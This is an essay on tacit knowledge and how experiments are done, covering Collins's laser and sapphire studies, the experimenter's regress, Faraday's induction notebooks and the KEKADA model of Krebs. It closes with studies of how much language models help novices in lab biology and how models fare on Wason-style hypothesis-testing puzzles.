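In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. It cost at most about £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at five in North America.

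None of the laboratories had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser, and many needed several visits. Learning from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser failed both times it was tried.

Scientists kept some of the missing knowledge secret. One told Collins that he always told the truth, but not the whole truth. But the builders also didn't know which details mattered. Collins explains in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* that people working from a circuit diagram naturally left a heavy component on the bench, which made the wire from it to the laser too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the component close to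 the laser.

Laser builders could also worry about details that didn't matter. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Two other laboratories built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

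Collins chose to study experimental physicists because tacit knowledge is easier to see in work with apparatus than in theoretical work, and he says this area is not typical of science as a whole. His study shows that written instructions can be insufficient, but not how often they are.

### The sapphire that rang too briefly

His later study followed physicists who wanted to use sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. They needed a material with a high quality factor, or Q, which means that it keeps vibrating for a long time after something sets it ringing. The vibration shrinks to 37% of its starting size after this many seconds:

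time = Q / (π × frequency)

At 40,000 vibrations a second, a Q of 20 million gives less than three minutes, and a Q of 400 million gives 53 minutes.

Collins (2000) writes in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* that a team at Moscow State University had been reporting sapphire Q values of up to 400 million for about 20 years, but nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

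The difficulty is that the crystal hangs from a thread, which also drains energy. The losses add up:

1 / measured Q = 1 / Q of the crystal + 1 / Q of the suspension

If the crystal's Q is 400 million and the suspension's is 57 million, the measured value is 50 million. If the crystal's Q were only 200 million, the measured value would still be 44 million. With a poor suspension, researchers therefore learn little about the sapphire, however well they choose which crystals to compare.

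Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, without getting a high value. He left a piece of sapphire in Glasgow, where the team tried 20 suspensions over three weeks and reached only about 20 million. He then checked his notebooks and told them that the piece wasn't as good as he had said. He returned in 1999 with another piece, and after another week of work they measured more than 100 million.

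The Glasgow physicists said they had mainly learned patience from him. When several runs in a morning gave the same value, they had been tempted to accept it, whereas he would go on for days, making tiny adjustments. He also made each run quicker by roughly halving the two and a half hours they spent pumping out air, and by using a much shorter thread, which spoiled fewer set-ups. The thread needed a little grease, which he got by running it behind his ear. Not everyone's skin was suitable, and the Glasgow notebook records a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

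Here the expert insisted on more runs. The Glasgow team, like many of Wason's students, ran fewer tests because they accepted an answer too soon.

Collins divides tacit knowledge into five kinds:

| Kind | Why papers leave it out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The scientist keeps it back, or the journal has no room | Laser builders who answered questions but volunteered nothing |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't think to mention it, and the learner doesn't think to ask | The very short thread |
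| Ostensive | Someone has to show it | How much grease is enough |
| Unrecognised | The expert doesn't realise that it matters | The varnish on Stradivari's violins |
| Uncognizable | People do it without knowing how | Speaking grammatically in one's native language |

As a field matures, scientists write down much of this tacit knowledge or manufacturers build it into equipment, so it should matter most in new areas of research.

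### The experimenter's regress

The Glasgow team kept going through months of failure because they trusted the Moscow physicists. Without that trust, they could reasonably have concluded that the high values were a mistake. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins argued that such doubts can become circular, a problem he called the experimenter's regress.

His main case was the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that Einstein's theory predicts. Around 1970 the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that waves were shaking heavy aluminium bars in his detectors. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. The argument goes like this:

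1. To find out whether waves that strong reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector.
2. Building one takes tacit skill, so following the instructions doesn't guarantee a good detector.
3. Physicists therefore have to judge a detector by whether it gives the right result.
4. The right result is a signal if there are waves and no signal if there aren't, and nobody yet knows which is the case.

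Scientists can't tell whether a gravitational-wave detector works without knowing what it should detect, and they need a working detector to find that out. Weber could say that his critics had built poor detectors, and they could say that his was producing false signals. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) summarises the argument that only an agreement from outside the experiment can break this circle.

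The third premise is the most doubtful. Allan Franklin, in *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, quotes Collins's own remark that nobody doubted whether a laser was working. Success in the sapphire experiment was nearly as easy to judge, because most mistakes lower the measured Q and very few raise it.

Franklin's main objection is that physicists can also test a detector with a signal they produce themselves. They could give the aluminium bar a small electrical push of known strength and see whether the detector registered it. This is called calibration, and it serves the same purpose as the positive control that Ellen's supervisor insisted on.

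Collins replied that people could still argue about whether an electrical push affects the bar as a gravitational wave would. Weber could have defended his claim for longer by refusing to accept the test. Franklin answered that the gravitational-wave case is unusual, because in most experiments the substitute signal is plainly good enough.

How much this doubt matters can be estimated. A physicist who thinks there is an even chance that the waves exist, and an even chance that her detector works, is in Ellen's position: silence leaves a one-in-three chance of waves. Now suppose the detector passes the electrical test, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that the test is misleading and the detector would miss real waves. Silence then lowers the probability to:

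(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%

Ten more detectors that pass the same test and stay silent would leave her at 17%, because the same doubt about the test applies to all of them. A second, independent kind of test with its own 20% chance of being misleading would lower the figure to about 4%, if the detector could miss waves only when both tests were misleading. Collins is right that calibration can't settle the matter with certainty, but it can make one answer far more likely, especially when the checks have different weaknesses.

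Weber's critics had evidence besides calibration. According to Nautilus, they questioned whether his apparatus could time signals as closely as he reported, and they objected that he had found matching signals in data recorded four hours apart. By 1975, physicists had agreed that his claim was unsupported. Collins says he never meant that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible, so he and Franklin disagree less than the word "regress" suggests.

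### Tinkering, and what to count

In 1981 the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina described laboratory scientists as tinkerers who shape their experiments around the materials and equipment at hand. A chemist may choose a less informative measurement because the instrument for it is available this week. This can be a reasonable choice, since the better measurement could mean waiting months.

The TEA laser's builders developed its second version by tinkering. They replaced a row of pins with fins, which didn't work well. They guessed that the electric field was too even and added wires to disturb it. The laser improved, but not in the way they had expected. One scientist told Collins that he had four theories of how these lasers worked, all contradicting each other.

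Much of a laboratory's time goes into runs like these. *Studying laboratories*, a set of lecture slides, quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's remark that "experiments do not work". The Glasgow team's 20 suspensions tested ideas about threads and grease, but no hypothesis about sapphire. Whether they count as one experiment or 20 depends on the question the person counting has in mind. Counts taken from published papers will usually be too low, because papers leave out most failed runs. This omission also matters for whether AI could acquire research taste from records. Collins suggested that papers should state how many runs a result first took and how many it takes now.

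As the biologists' error rates suggested, experts may need fewer attempts because more of theirs work. If an experimenter can tell which attempts have worked, the average number she needs is:

attempts = working results needed / share of attempts that work

Suppose someone who chooses experiments well needs three working results to reach an answer, and someone who chooses badly needs six. Suppose also that 60% of attempts work in skilled hands and 20% in unskilled hands.

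| | Chooses well | Chooses badly |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled hands | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
| Unskilled hands | 15 attempts | 30 attempts |

The skilled experimenter finishes first, even though she chooses her experiments badly and the unskilled one chooses them well. An observer who counted only attempts might think she was better at designing experiments. If the technique worked 95% of the time for experts and 90% for novices, practical skill would save almost no attempts.

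### Whether AI help replaces practice

Language models can answer questions that a journal article can't, so they might pass on some of what the laser builders had to learn from visits. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. The participants worked on a series of biology tasks for eight weeks without a teacher.

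Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a benefit even if the models had doubled the odds of finishing. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

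In the cell-growing task, 69% of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The people with language models also succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. This is some evidence that advice can reduce the number of experiments people need, at least with an established technique.

The 55% is interesting because specialists had expected this task to depend on skills learned from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Video can show some of what Collins called ostensive knowledge, which physicists in 1971 had to travel to see.

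Bad plans were an obstacle as well as lack of practical skill. Hong and colleagues' records for one of the harder tasks suggested that 56 of the 77 people with language models had got the planning right, and only 12 of them succeeded. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the notebooks and chat records for that task and found that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt. The others often lacked one because the models had given them wrong advice. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41%, not 21%. Even so, 17 of the 29 failed, and people who had a good plan may also have been better at the practical work.

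Models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) already found a clear benefit from help with planning. Language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on tasks done entirely on computers.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, is more positive about how useful language models are in laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports the institute's findings that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model, and that models were more helpful than PhD-level experts when experiments went wrong. If so, models can supply some of the advice that used to require a visit from an expert, though novices still have to do the work by hand.

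Judging whether an experiment worked may depend less on manual skill. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a test of 100 tasks in interpreting raw data from routine laboratory work, and reports improvements from one of the company's models to the next. But *Beyond the Desk* (2026) points out that laboratory and field scientists also judge problems by sight, touch and even smell, and some of this evidence is never recorded as data. One scientist interviewed for that study thought it better to leave some jobs to people, partly because a laboratory is too "noisy" for current AI tools.

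Better advice can also leave laboratories with more experiments to run. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a survey of 637 scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Respondents came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

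## Laboratory notebooks of Faraday, Ampère and Krebs

A laboratory notebook often records, in order and with dates, the failed runs that journal articles leave out. The British scientist Michael Faraday, whose experiments on electricity and magnetism led to modern field theory, left one of the fullest sets of notebooks. Steinle, in *Faraday, Michael*, reports that Faraday usually wrote up his notes every day, numbered each entry, and made indexes so he could find experiments from more than ten years before. The French physicist André-Marie Ampère, who worked on some of the same problems, kept much less orderly records.

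Notebooks are better evidence of what scientists did than of what they were thinking. Downes, in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, points out that scientists mostly write down results and procedures they may need again. The physicist Robert Millikan, for example, filled his notebooks with columns of figures and remarks such as "beautiful, publish this".

### From attraction to rotation

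In 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a wire carrying an electric current turns a nearby compass needle. Others rushed to experiment, and the following summer an editor asked Faraday to review what they had written. *Frank James on Davy, Faraday, and electro-magnetic rotations* explains that Faraday decided to repeat the published experiments to understand them. He started on 3 September 1821.

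Gross (2009), in *The Continuity of Scientific Discovery and Its Communication*, follows the diary from that day. Faraday noted where the wire seemed to attract the needle and where it seemed to repel it. Looking more closely, he found four such positions for each pole, two of attraction and two of repulsion. He drew them from above, and then drew them again as if the needle stayed still and the wire moved. The positions now lay around the pole, and he concluded that the wire was trying to move in a circle. (A child on a merry-go-round comes towards a parent on one side and moves away on the other, although nothing is attracting or repelling her.)

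Faraday's first attempt to produce the circular motion failed. He then put a magnetic needle in a tube of mercury and supported a wire with a cork, so that the wire could move through the mercury while carrying a current. The wire went round the needle. The next day he built a version that showed the motion more clearly.

Faraday got the idea of rotation by redrawing results he already had, much as the immunologists solved the puzzle of the two diseases by talking about their existing results. The philosopher David Gooding, who repeated Faraday's experiments, calls provisional ways of seeing a result "construals". *Precipitate Replications* (Tweney, Mears and colleagues, 2002) reports Gooding's conclusion that Faraday was making sense of chaotic appearances more than testing hypotheses. Readers of Faraday's published paper couldn't have followed this process, because he rearranged the order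 of events to make his conclusion easier to understand.

### More than a hundred experiments on induction

Faraday thought that if electricity could produce magnetism, magnetism should be able to produce electricity. He looked for this effect in 1824, twice in 1825 and again in 1828, and found nothing. He had been looking for a lasting current, but a magnet produces a current in a coil only while one of them is moving or the magnetism is changing.

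Whether he was right to keep trying depends on how similar the failures were. Suppose he had begun with an even chance that the effect existed, and an even chance that any one attempt would reveal it if it did. After four independent failures, the probability that it existed would be:

(0.5 × 0.5⁴) / (0.5 × 0.5⁴ + 0.5) = 6%

But if all four attempts shared one possible flaw, as the gravitational-wave detectors might have, the probability would still be one in three. He had good reason to try again, provided he changed something that could affect the result.

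He succeeded in 1831. The table gives some of the main steps. A galvanometer is an instrument that detects small currents.

| Date | What Faraday did | What he saw |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August | Wound two coils on an iron ring and connected one to a battery | A compass needle near the other coil's wire swung and settled back, then swung again when he disconnected the battery |
| 24 September | Tried two coils without iron | Nothing |
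| 24 September | Wound a coil on an iron cylinder and touched the cylinder to magnets | The needle moved whenever he made or broke contact |
| 1 October | Tried two coils without iron again, with ten times as many battery plates | The galvanometer jerked very slightly |
| 17 October | Pushed a magnet into a coil and pulled it out | The galvanometer moved one way, then the other |
| 28 October | Turned a copper disc between the poles of a large magnet | The galvanometer moved as the disc turned |

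Tweney and Hoffner (1987), in *Understanding The Microstructure of Science*, analysed more than 100 experiments that Faraday ran between 29 August and 4 November. He did them on only about ten days, so he must have averaged at least ten a day. Most needed little more than connecting a wire or moving a magnet.

Tweney and Hoffner divided Faraday's diary into short statements and classed them as ideas or actions. They then drew a graph whose line moved right when he observed something new, down when he didn't, and back when an observation turned out to be false. The line moved right quickly at first, slowly or not at all in the middle, and right again towards the end before finishing straight down, which shows that even Faraday ran many experiments that revealed nothing new.

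The graph also had few branches. People solving laboratory puzzles often work through the alternatives until they have ruled out the dead ends, but Faraday soon abandoned any line of inquiry that gave no results. In the first two days he looked for a spark and for chemical changes from the new current, found neither and moved on. By late November he had produced a spark.

Tweney and Hoffner argue that Dunbar and Klahr's picture of a search through two spaces doesn't suit this work, because Faraday had no finite list of hypotheses or experiments and was pursuing several goals at once. This also makes it hard to say how many experiments he needed. He discovered induction in the first experiment of the series, but if his earlier failures are included, it took him at least five attempts over nearly seven years. If the goal was to understand what the current depended on, he needed most of the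 work that went into *Experimental researches in electricity*, the paper he presented to the Royal Society on 24 November.

### Confirming early and refuting late

Tweney and colleagues describe Faraday's strategy in 1831 as "confirm early-disconfirm late". At first he ignored results that might count against his expectations and pursued those that supported them. Later he tried to refute his ideas.

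The coils without iron, for example, showed no effect on 24 September. If Faraday had accepted this result, he would have concluded that induction needs iron. Instead he tried a bigger battery a week later and saw the slight jerk. Early in a project, when the effect is weak and the apparatus crude, a negative result often reflects a failure of the experiment. Participants in the simulated worlds also did worse when they gave up hypotheses too readily.

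But a researcher who looks for confirming evidence early also has to look for disconfirming evidence later. In November 1820 the French physicist Augustin Fresnel announced that he had decomposed water using a stationary magnet, which would have meant that the magnet was producing a current. Ampère said he had noticed something similar. Both withdrew their claims before the end of the year.

The pattern also depends on how psychologists interpret a diary. Working independently, Tweney and Hoffner agreed more than 90% of the time on how to divide Faraday's diary into statements, but only about 60% of the time on what kind of action he was taking. They repeatedly tried to improve their categories, but agreement didn't increase, probably because choosing a category often required knowing the physics and Faraday's wider aims.

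### Exploratory experimentation

Some of Faraday's experiments did test an idea. In 1824 the French physicist François Arago had found that a spinning copper disc drags a compass needle round with it, which was puzzling because copper isn't normally magnetic. The day after discovering induction, Faraday wondered whether induced currents were the cause, and his experiment with a copper disc in October supported the idea. But he had no theory that predicted what would happen with different coils, with and without iron.

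The historian of science Friedrich Steinle calls this second kind of work exploratory experimentation, the systematic variation of conditions to find regularities. In *Entering New Fields*, Steinle (1997) contrasts it with the "standard view", in which a specific theory drives each experiment. Scientists typically explore when they have no theory, or even no suitable concepts for describing what they see.

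Faraday's main procedure, according to Steinle's entry on him, was to vary one condition after another, look for things that always went together, and try to state these regularities as laws. He then arranged the experiments in a chain, so that each effect followed from the one before. When existing words couldn't express a regularity, he coined new ones or gave old ones a new use. For induction he used "magnetic curves", the lines that iron filings form around a magnet, and related the current to the way a wire cut across them. For 20 years he treated the curves only as a useful description. In 1851, after they had worked for a huge range of effects, he said that they were probably more than that.

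To test the idea that induction needs iron, an experimenter can compare two coils with and without it. To explore induction, she would also vary the battery, the length of wire, the direction of winding and the way the magnet moves, even if she has no reason to think some of these changes matter. Exploration usually takes more experiments, but it can reveal a condition that no one had suspected, such as motion.

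Ampère used both methods too. In 1820 he wanted to know how a current turns a compass needle, but the Earth's magnetism was also pulling on the needle. He cancelled the Earth's effect and saw the needle settle at right angles to the wire. To describe which way it pointed, he imagined a person lying along the wire and facing the needle, with the current running from feet to head. The needle's north pole always turned towards the person's left. Soon afterwards he proposed that magnets contain circulating electric currents, and he tested this by making coils of wire behave like magnets.

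*Challenging Established Concepts* (Steinle, 2002) treats Ampère's work as a case of exploratory experimentation. In a later book comparing Ampère with Faraday, Steinle notes that the two men ended up with incompatible theories. Careful exploration of the same phenomena can evidently lead to different explanations, since Ampère explained the forces as acting directly at a distance, while Faraday's approach led to fields.

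Many philosophers would object that nobody explores without some theory. Faraday wound wire around an iron ring because he was already convinced that magnetism could produce electricity. He varied the iron and the battery, but presumably not factors he thought irrelevant. Tweney and Hoffner also suggest that his larger aims, such as developing a field-like theory of force, helped him decide which lines of research to pursue.

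Steinle's definition of exploratory experimentation allows for general beliefs, because it excludes only experiments driven by a specific theory. A scientist can use a general belief to decide where to look without predicting what she will find. Faraday expected magnetism to produce electricity, but he didn't expect the current to last only a moment. I think the distinction between exploratory and theory-driven experiments still holds as a matter of degree, though it can be hard to apply to a notebook. When Faraday wrote that he had seen no effect, he may have been testing a prediction or just trying something.

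The students who ran BigTrak programs without a hypothesis did something similar on a small scale. But they knew that someone had designed the key to have one function, while Faraday couldn't know how many effects he was dealing with.

Exploration can also look aimless to people who read about it later. Faraday spent most of 1856 studying the colours of gold and wrote 1,160 numbered entries. He began with a familiar reaction that turns dissolved gold into solid particles. Some historians took work like this as a sign that his powers were declining.

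Tweney and colleagues repeated the reaction. They had to work out the recipe themselves because Faraday had written only that he used a "standard weak solution" of gold. In ordinary light, the cloudy particles looked quite different from both the clear yellow solution and a clear red fluid that also contained gold. But when the researchers shone a beam of light through all three, the red fluid scattered it as the particles did, while the yellow solution didn't.

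Faraday noticed a red fluid on 6 February while visiting a friend who was making thin films of gold. He kept some and returned to it 12 days later. It turned out to be a colloid, a fluid containing solid particles too small to see, and the first anyone had made from a metal. His work with ordinary particles had probably prepared him to see that the fluid was odd.

### A program that follows up surprises

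The biochemist Hans Krebs also made discoveries by following up odd results. Kulkarni and Simon (1990), in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, describe KEKADA, a program they introduced in 1988 to reproduce his discovery of how the body makes urea. They based it on a study by the historian Frederic Holmes, who had used Krebs's papers and laboratory notebooks, as well as interviews with him many years later.

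The liver turns ammonia, which is poisonous, into urea, which the body can get rid of. In 1932 Krebs showed that it does this in a cycle:

1. Ornithine + ammonia + carbon dioxide → citrulline + water
2. Citrulline + ammonia → arginine + water
3. Arginine + water → ornithine + urea

The third reaction regenerates the ornithine that the first one used, so a small amount of ornithine can help produce a lot of urea. An experimenter can test this by adding a little ornithine to liver tissue and checking whether the tissue produces far more urea than the ornithine could have supplied.

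KEKADA starts with a surprising result. It proposes hypotheses to explain the surprise, chooses one, designs experiments and predicts their results as a range, such as 2 to 10 units of urea. A person then types in the actual result. If it is 20 units, the program drops its current plan and investigates the new surprise.

It has several general strategies for doing so:

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
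| Make the effect larger | Use a longer coil to get more induced current |
| Find out how general it is | If ornithine behaves oddly, try other amino acids |
| Find out which factors matter | Leave out one ingredient at a time |
| Divide the process | If a two-stage reaction fails, check each stage |
| Connect it with another surprise | Ask whether two odd reactions are steps in one process |

Kulkarni and Simon also gave the program a problem that Krebs worked on in 1933. The starting point was the surprising finding that ornithine produces ammonia in kidney tissue. Changing the apparatus didn't enlarge the effect, so the program tested other amino acids, which also produced ammonia. One of them, glutamic acid, yielded less of another product than expected. The program proposed adding arsenite, which should have blocked a side reaction without affecting the ammonia, but the amount of ammonia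 rose. Its next hypothesis was that glutamic acid might be combining with ammonia, and testing the two together showed that they form glutamine.

Each surprise narrowed the range of experiments worth considering, from all the amino acids to one of them and then to one reaction. But the program could detect a surprise only because it had enough chemical knowledge to make predictions. Of its 43 heuristics, 28 apply to any field and 15 only to a particular one, such as biochemistry. This resembles the mix of general and specific skills in the memory study, although the exact numbers depend on how the programmers divided the rules.

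Following every surprise would be riskier in a real laboratory, where many surprises are errors, as Dunbar's molecular biologists knew. KEKADA does not routinely repeat an experiment before changing direction, so it could waste a lot of work on contaminated samples. Faraday's habit of ignoring awkward results at first would have protected it from some of these errors, at the risk of missing a discovery.

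### What a match with Krebs can prove

KEKADA shows that a fairly small set of rules can lead to Krebs's discovery, given the right knowledge and experimental results. This counts against the idea that such discoveries require an inexplicable flash of genius. The program is weaker evidence that Krebs used those rules, because Kulkarni and Simon took them from the record of his work, so the program should be expected to fit that record.

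KEKADA's performance on other problems is therefore more impressive. It also rediscovered the structure of ordinary alcohol and a form of electromagnetic induction, and it used 31 of its 43 heuristics on more than one task. However, its designers, Kulkarni and Simon, knew the answers to all of these problems. They say that scientists use heuristics the program lacks, and that in its existing form it would not make a good experimental scientist.

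Downes objects that the program represents one person's thinking, although Krebs worked with an assistant, Kurt Henseleit. For much of the project, Henseleit did all the experimental work and took the notes while Krebs concentrated on theory. Some of the rules the program attributes to Krebs may have come from conversations between the two. The program could still be a useful account of how to make the discovery, but it would be a poor guide to how either man thought.

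In *The discovery of the urea cycle*, Graßhoff (1998) argues that explaining a discovery requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. To show that following surprises mattered, a researcher has to show that the work would have gone differently without it, with everything else the same. This can't be tested on Krebs himself, but one could switch off the surprise rule in Kulkarni and Simon's program, KEKADA, and count the extra experiments it needed. Their 1990 account lists the program's discoveries but doesn't make that comparison.

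### Famous experimenters and the number of experiments

Faraday ran a hundred or more experiments in about ten working days, which is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that experts need fewer experiments. Many of his trials were so quick that it made sense to try things freely. He also kept experimenting after the discovery, when someone less curious might have published and stopped.

But a novice might have needed 1,000 experiments to learn as much, or might never have learned it. No notebook records a novice working on the same problem with the same equipment. The closest comparison may be a study by Elizabeth Cavicchi, described by Tweney and colleagues. She found that Faraday's confusions while investigating magnetism in 1845 resembled those of a student exploring bar magnets and iron needles. This suggests that experts and beginners can be puzzled in similar ways, but the study involved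 one student working on a different problem, and it doesn't compare how many experiments each would need.

It is also unclear who counted as a domain expert in electromagnetism in 1820, when the field was a few months old. Ampère was 45 and had done no systematic research in physics. He had mathematical skill and strong views about scientific method, but little experience with experiments like these.

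Historians also mostly study people who succeeded. Suppose 90 of 100 scientists follow up surprises, ten of the 100 make an important discovery, and following up surprises has no effect on the chance of making one. About nine of the ten discoverers' notebooks will then show them following up surprises, and a reader could mistake this common habit for a cause of their success.

Failures by capable people help a little with this problem. In 1822 Ampère hung a copper ring inside a coil carrying a current, brought up a strong magnet, and saw the ring move. He had probably seen an effect of induction nine years before Faraday. He attributed the movement to temporary magnetism in the copper, perhaps from traces of iron, and didn't pursue it. That was a reasonable explanation at the time, and Faraday himself missed induction four times.

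## Language models on the tasks designed for people

A researcher can give one puzzle to a dozen language models, calculate how much each of their tests could have revealed, and repeat the experiment with different instructions. Researchers can't do this with historical cases like Faraday's, since they can't give a novice his problem with the same equipment.

The main risk is that the answers were in the models' training data, since Wason's 2-4-6 problem appears in many textbooks and web pages. Researchers therefore write new rules, rename the objects, or keep their puzzles private. *SciGame* (2026), which tests whether models can discover scientific laws through simulated experiments, includes both the real form of a law and an altered one, so recalling the real law isn't enough.

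These precautions stop a model from repeating a memorised answer, but a model trained on accounts of Wason's students may still have learned that the first guess is probably too narrow. That hint would help with any puzzle with the same design, and most human participants don't have it.

### New rules for the number puzzle

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, April 2026) tested eight models on a version of Wason's puzzle. Each game began with three numbers that fitted four rules, such as "all odd" and "the middle number is the largest", and one of the four was the hidden rule. In each of up to 45 tests, the model guessed the rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted the hidden rule. A game counted as a success if any guess was right, even if the model later dropped it.

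The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, QwQ-32B, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and three sizes of Qwen3. The Qwen3 models played both with and without "thinking", or writing out their reasoning before they answer. This made 11 set-ups, and each played 80 games.

For each set-up, Jhaveri and colleagues divided the number of negative tests by the number of positive ones. The ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so positive tests outnumbered negative ones in every set-up. Wason's students had a ratio of 1.79 if their first announcement was right and 0.24 if it was wrong. Success rates across the set-ups ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model with thinking turned off to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

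Two changes to the instructions came from research on people. One told the model to pick a property of its last triple and try the opposite. The other asked for two rules, as in the DAX and MED puzzle. The table averages the results across set-ups.

| | Success | Negative tests per positive test | Tests before success |
|---|---|---|---|
| With thinking, usual instructions | 42% | 0.30 | 10.0 |
| With thinking, try opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 8.6 |
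| With thinking, find two rules | 57% | 0.65 | 9.1 |
| Without thinking, usual instructions | 19% | 0.44 | 4.5 |
| Without thinking, try opposites | 25% | 0.50 | 7.1 |
| Without thinking, find two rules | 13% | 0.46 | 4.0 |

The improvement from 42% to 56% that Jhaveri and colleagues emphasise is the average for the set-ups with thinking. Without thinking, asking for two rules made the models slightly worse.

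Set-ups with a higher ratio of negative tests tended to succeed more often, but a lack of negative tests can't fully explain failure. Turning on thinking raised the success of all three Qwen3 models. The largest went from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. It presumably improved because it thought of better rules or interpreted the answers better.

The last column of the table is misleading because it counts only successful games. GPT-4o averaged zero tests per success because it found the rule only when its first guess was right. A better model can also look slower because it finds harder rules. Suppose a weak model finds an easy rule in 4 tests and never finds a hard one, while a strong model finds the easy rule in 3 tests and the hard one in 12. With equal numbers of easy and hard rules, the weak model averages 4 tests per success and the strong model averages 7.5.

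Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models on the tests that models had chosen when told to try opposites. After training, the models did about as well without the instruction as they had with it. The smallest Qwen3 almost tripled its success and more than doubled its ratio after training on tests that the largest one had chosen under that instruction.

Some of the benefit carried over to other problems. The smallest model attempted hard mathematics problems and could try again up to five times when it got one wrong. Training on its own number-puzzle tests raised its final score from 33% to 60% on one set of these problems and from 30% to 40% on another. The largest model's gains could easily be due to chance.

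### Rules about words

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) changed the puzzle from numbers to words because models had very likely seen the original. In one game, the player saw "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis" and had to discover the rule, which was "animals". The examples always came from a category narrower than the rule, in this case vertebrates, so the natural first guess was too specific and only a negative test could refute it. Players had 20 turns to test items or announce a rule.

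In results published in June 2026, twelve models played 100 games each. The best were reasoning models, which are trained to think before answering. GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% of the games, GPT-OSS-120B 68% and GLM-5 58%. Among the models without this training, DeepSeek-V3.1 did best at 41%, and the others solved 33% to 35%. The small reasoning models Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-Nano solved only 21% and 12%.

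GPT-5.2-Chat used positive tests only 27% of the time, compared with 66% to 82% for the ordinary models. Across all 12 models, models that used a larger share of positive tests succeeded less often (a correlation of −0.78). But the design gives negative tests an advantage they wouldn't have if first guesses were usually too broad.

Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5-Mini, compare the player's hypothesis with the true rule on every testing turn. For nearly all models, the hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of these turns. The share of tests that refuted the hypothesis ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. Even an ideal player would get some uninformative answers, so the gap between 59% and 100% exaggerates how far the models are from optimal play. The best model failed in a quarter of the games, which is clearer evidence of room for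 improvement.

In failed games, models more often produced hypotheses that only partly overlapped the rule. They also turned to hypotheses about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat produced at least one of these in 23 of its 25 failed games. This may be partly a result of failure, because a game still unsolved at turn 15 has had more turns for strange hypotheses to appear than one solved at turn 5.

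Each model also acted as the experimenter and answered its own questions, sometimes wrongly. Human checks of a sample of answers suggested that these mistakes had little effect on success.

### Finding which objects switch on a machine

Psychologists often use a "blicket detector" to study how people learn about causes. The machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. In one version any single blicket is enough, while another needs all of them at once. Adults tend to assume that any single blicket is enough. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that language models share this bias.

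Samiei, Yiu and colleagues gave the task to people and models in June 2026 (*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*), renaming the blickets "nexioms". Players could test any combination of four objects and stop when they liked. The table shows how many players identified both the nexioms and the rule, and how many tests the successful players ran on the "all" machine.

| | Right on the "any" machine | Right on the "all" machine | Tests when right on the "all" machine |
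|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 12.0 |

GPT-5 was right more often than people on the "all" machine and used about as many tests. Samiei and colleagues conclude that models still lag behind the top human explorers, who averaged 8.5 tests. But these six people were selected for their perfect answers, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. The model results are also less certain than 24 games would suggest, because the games were six puzzles played four times each.

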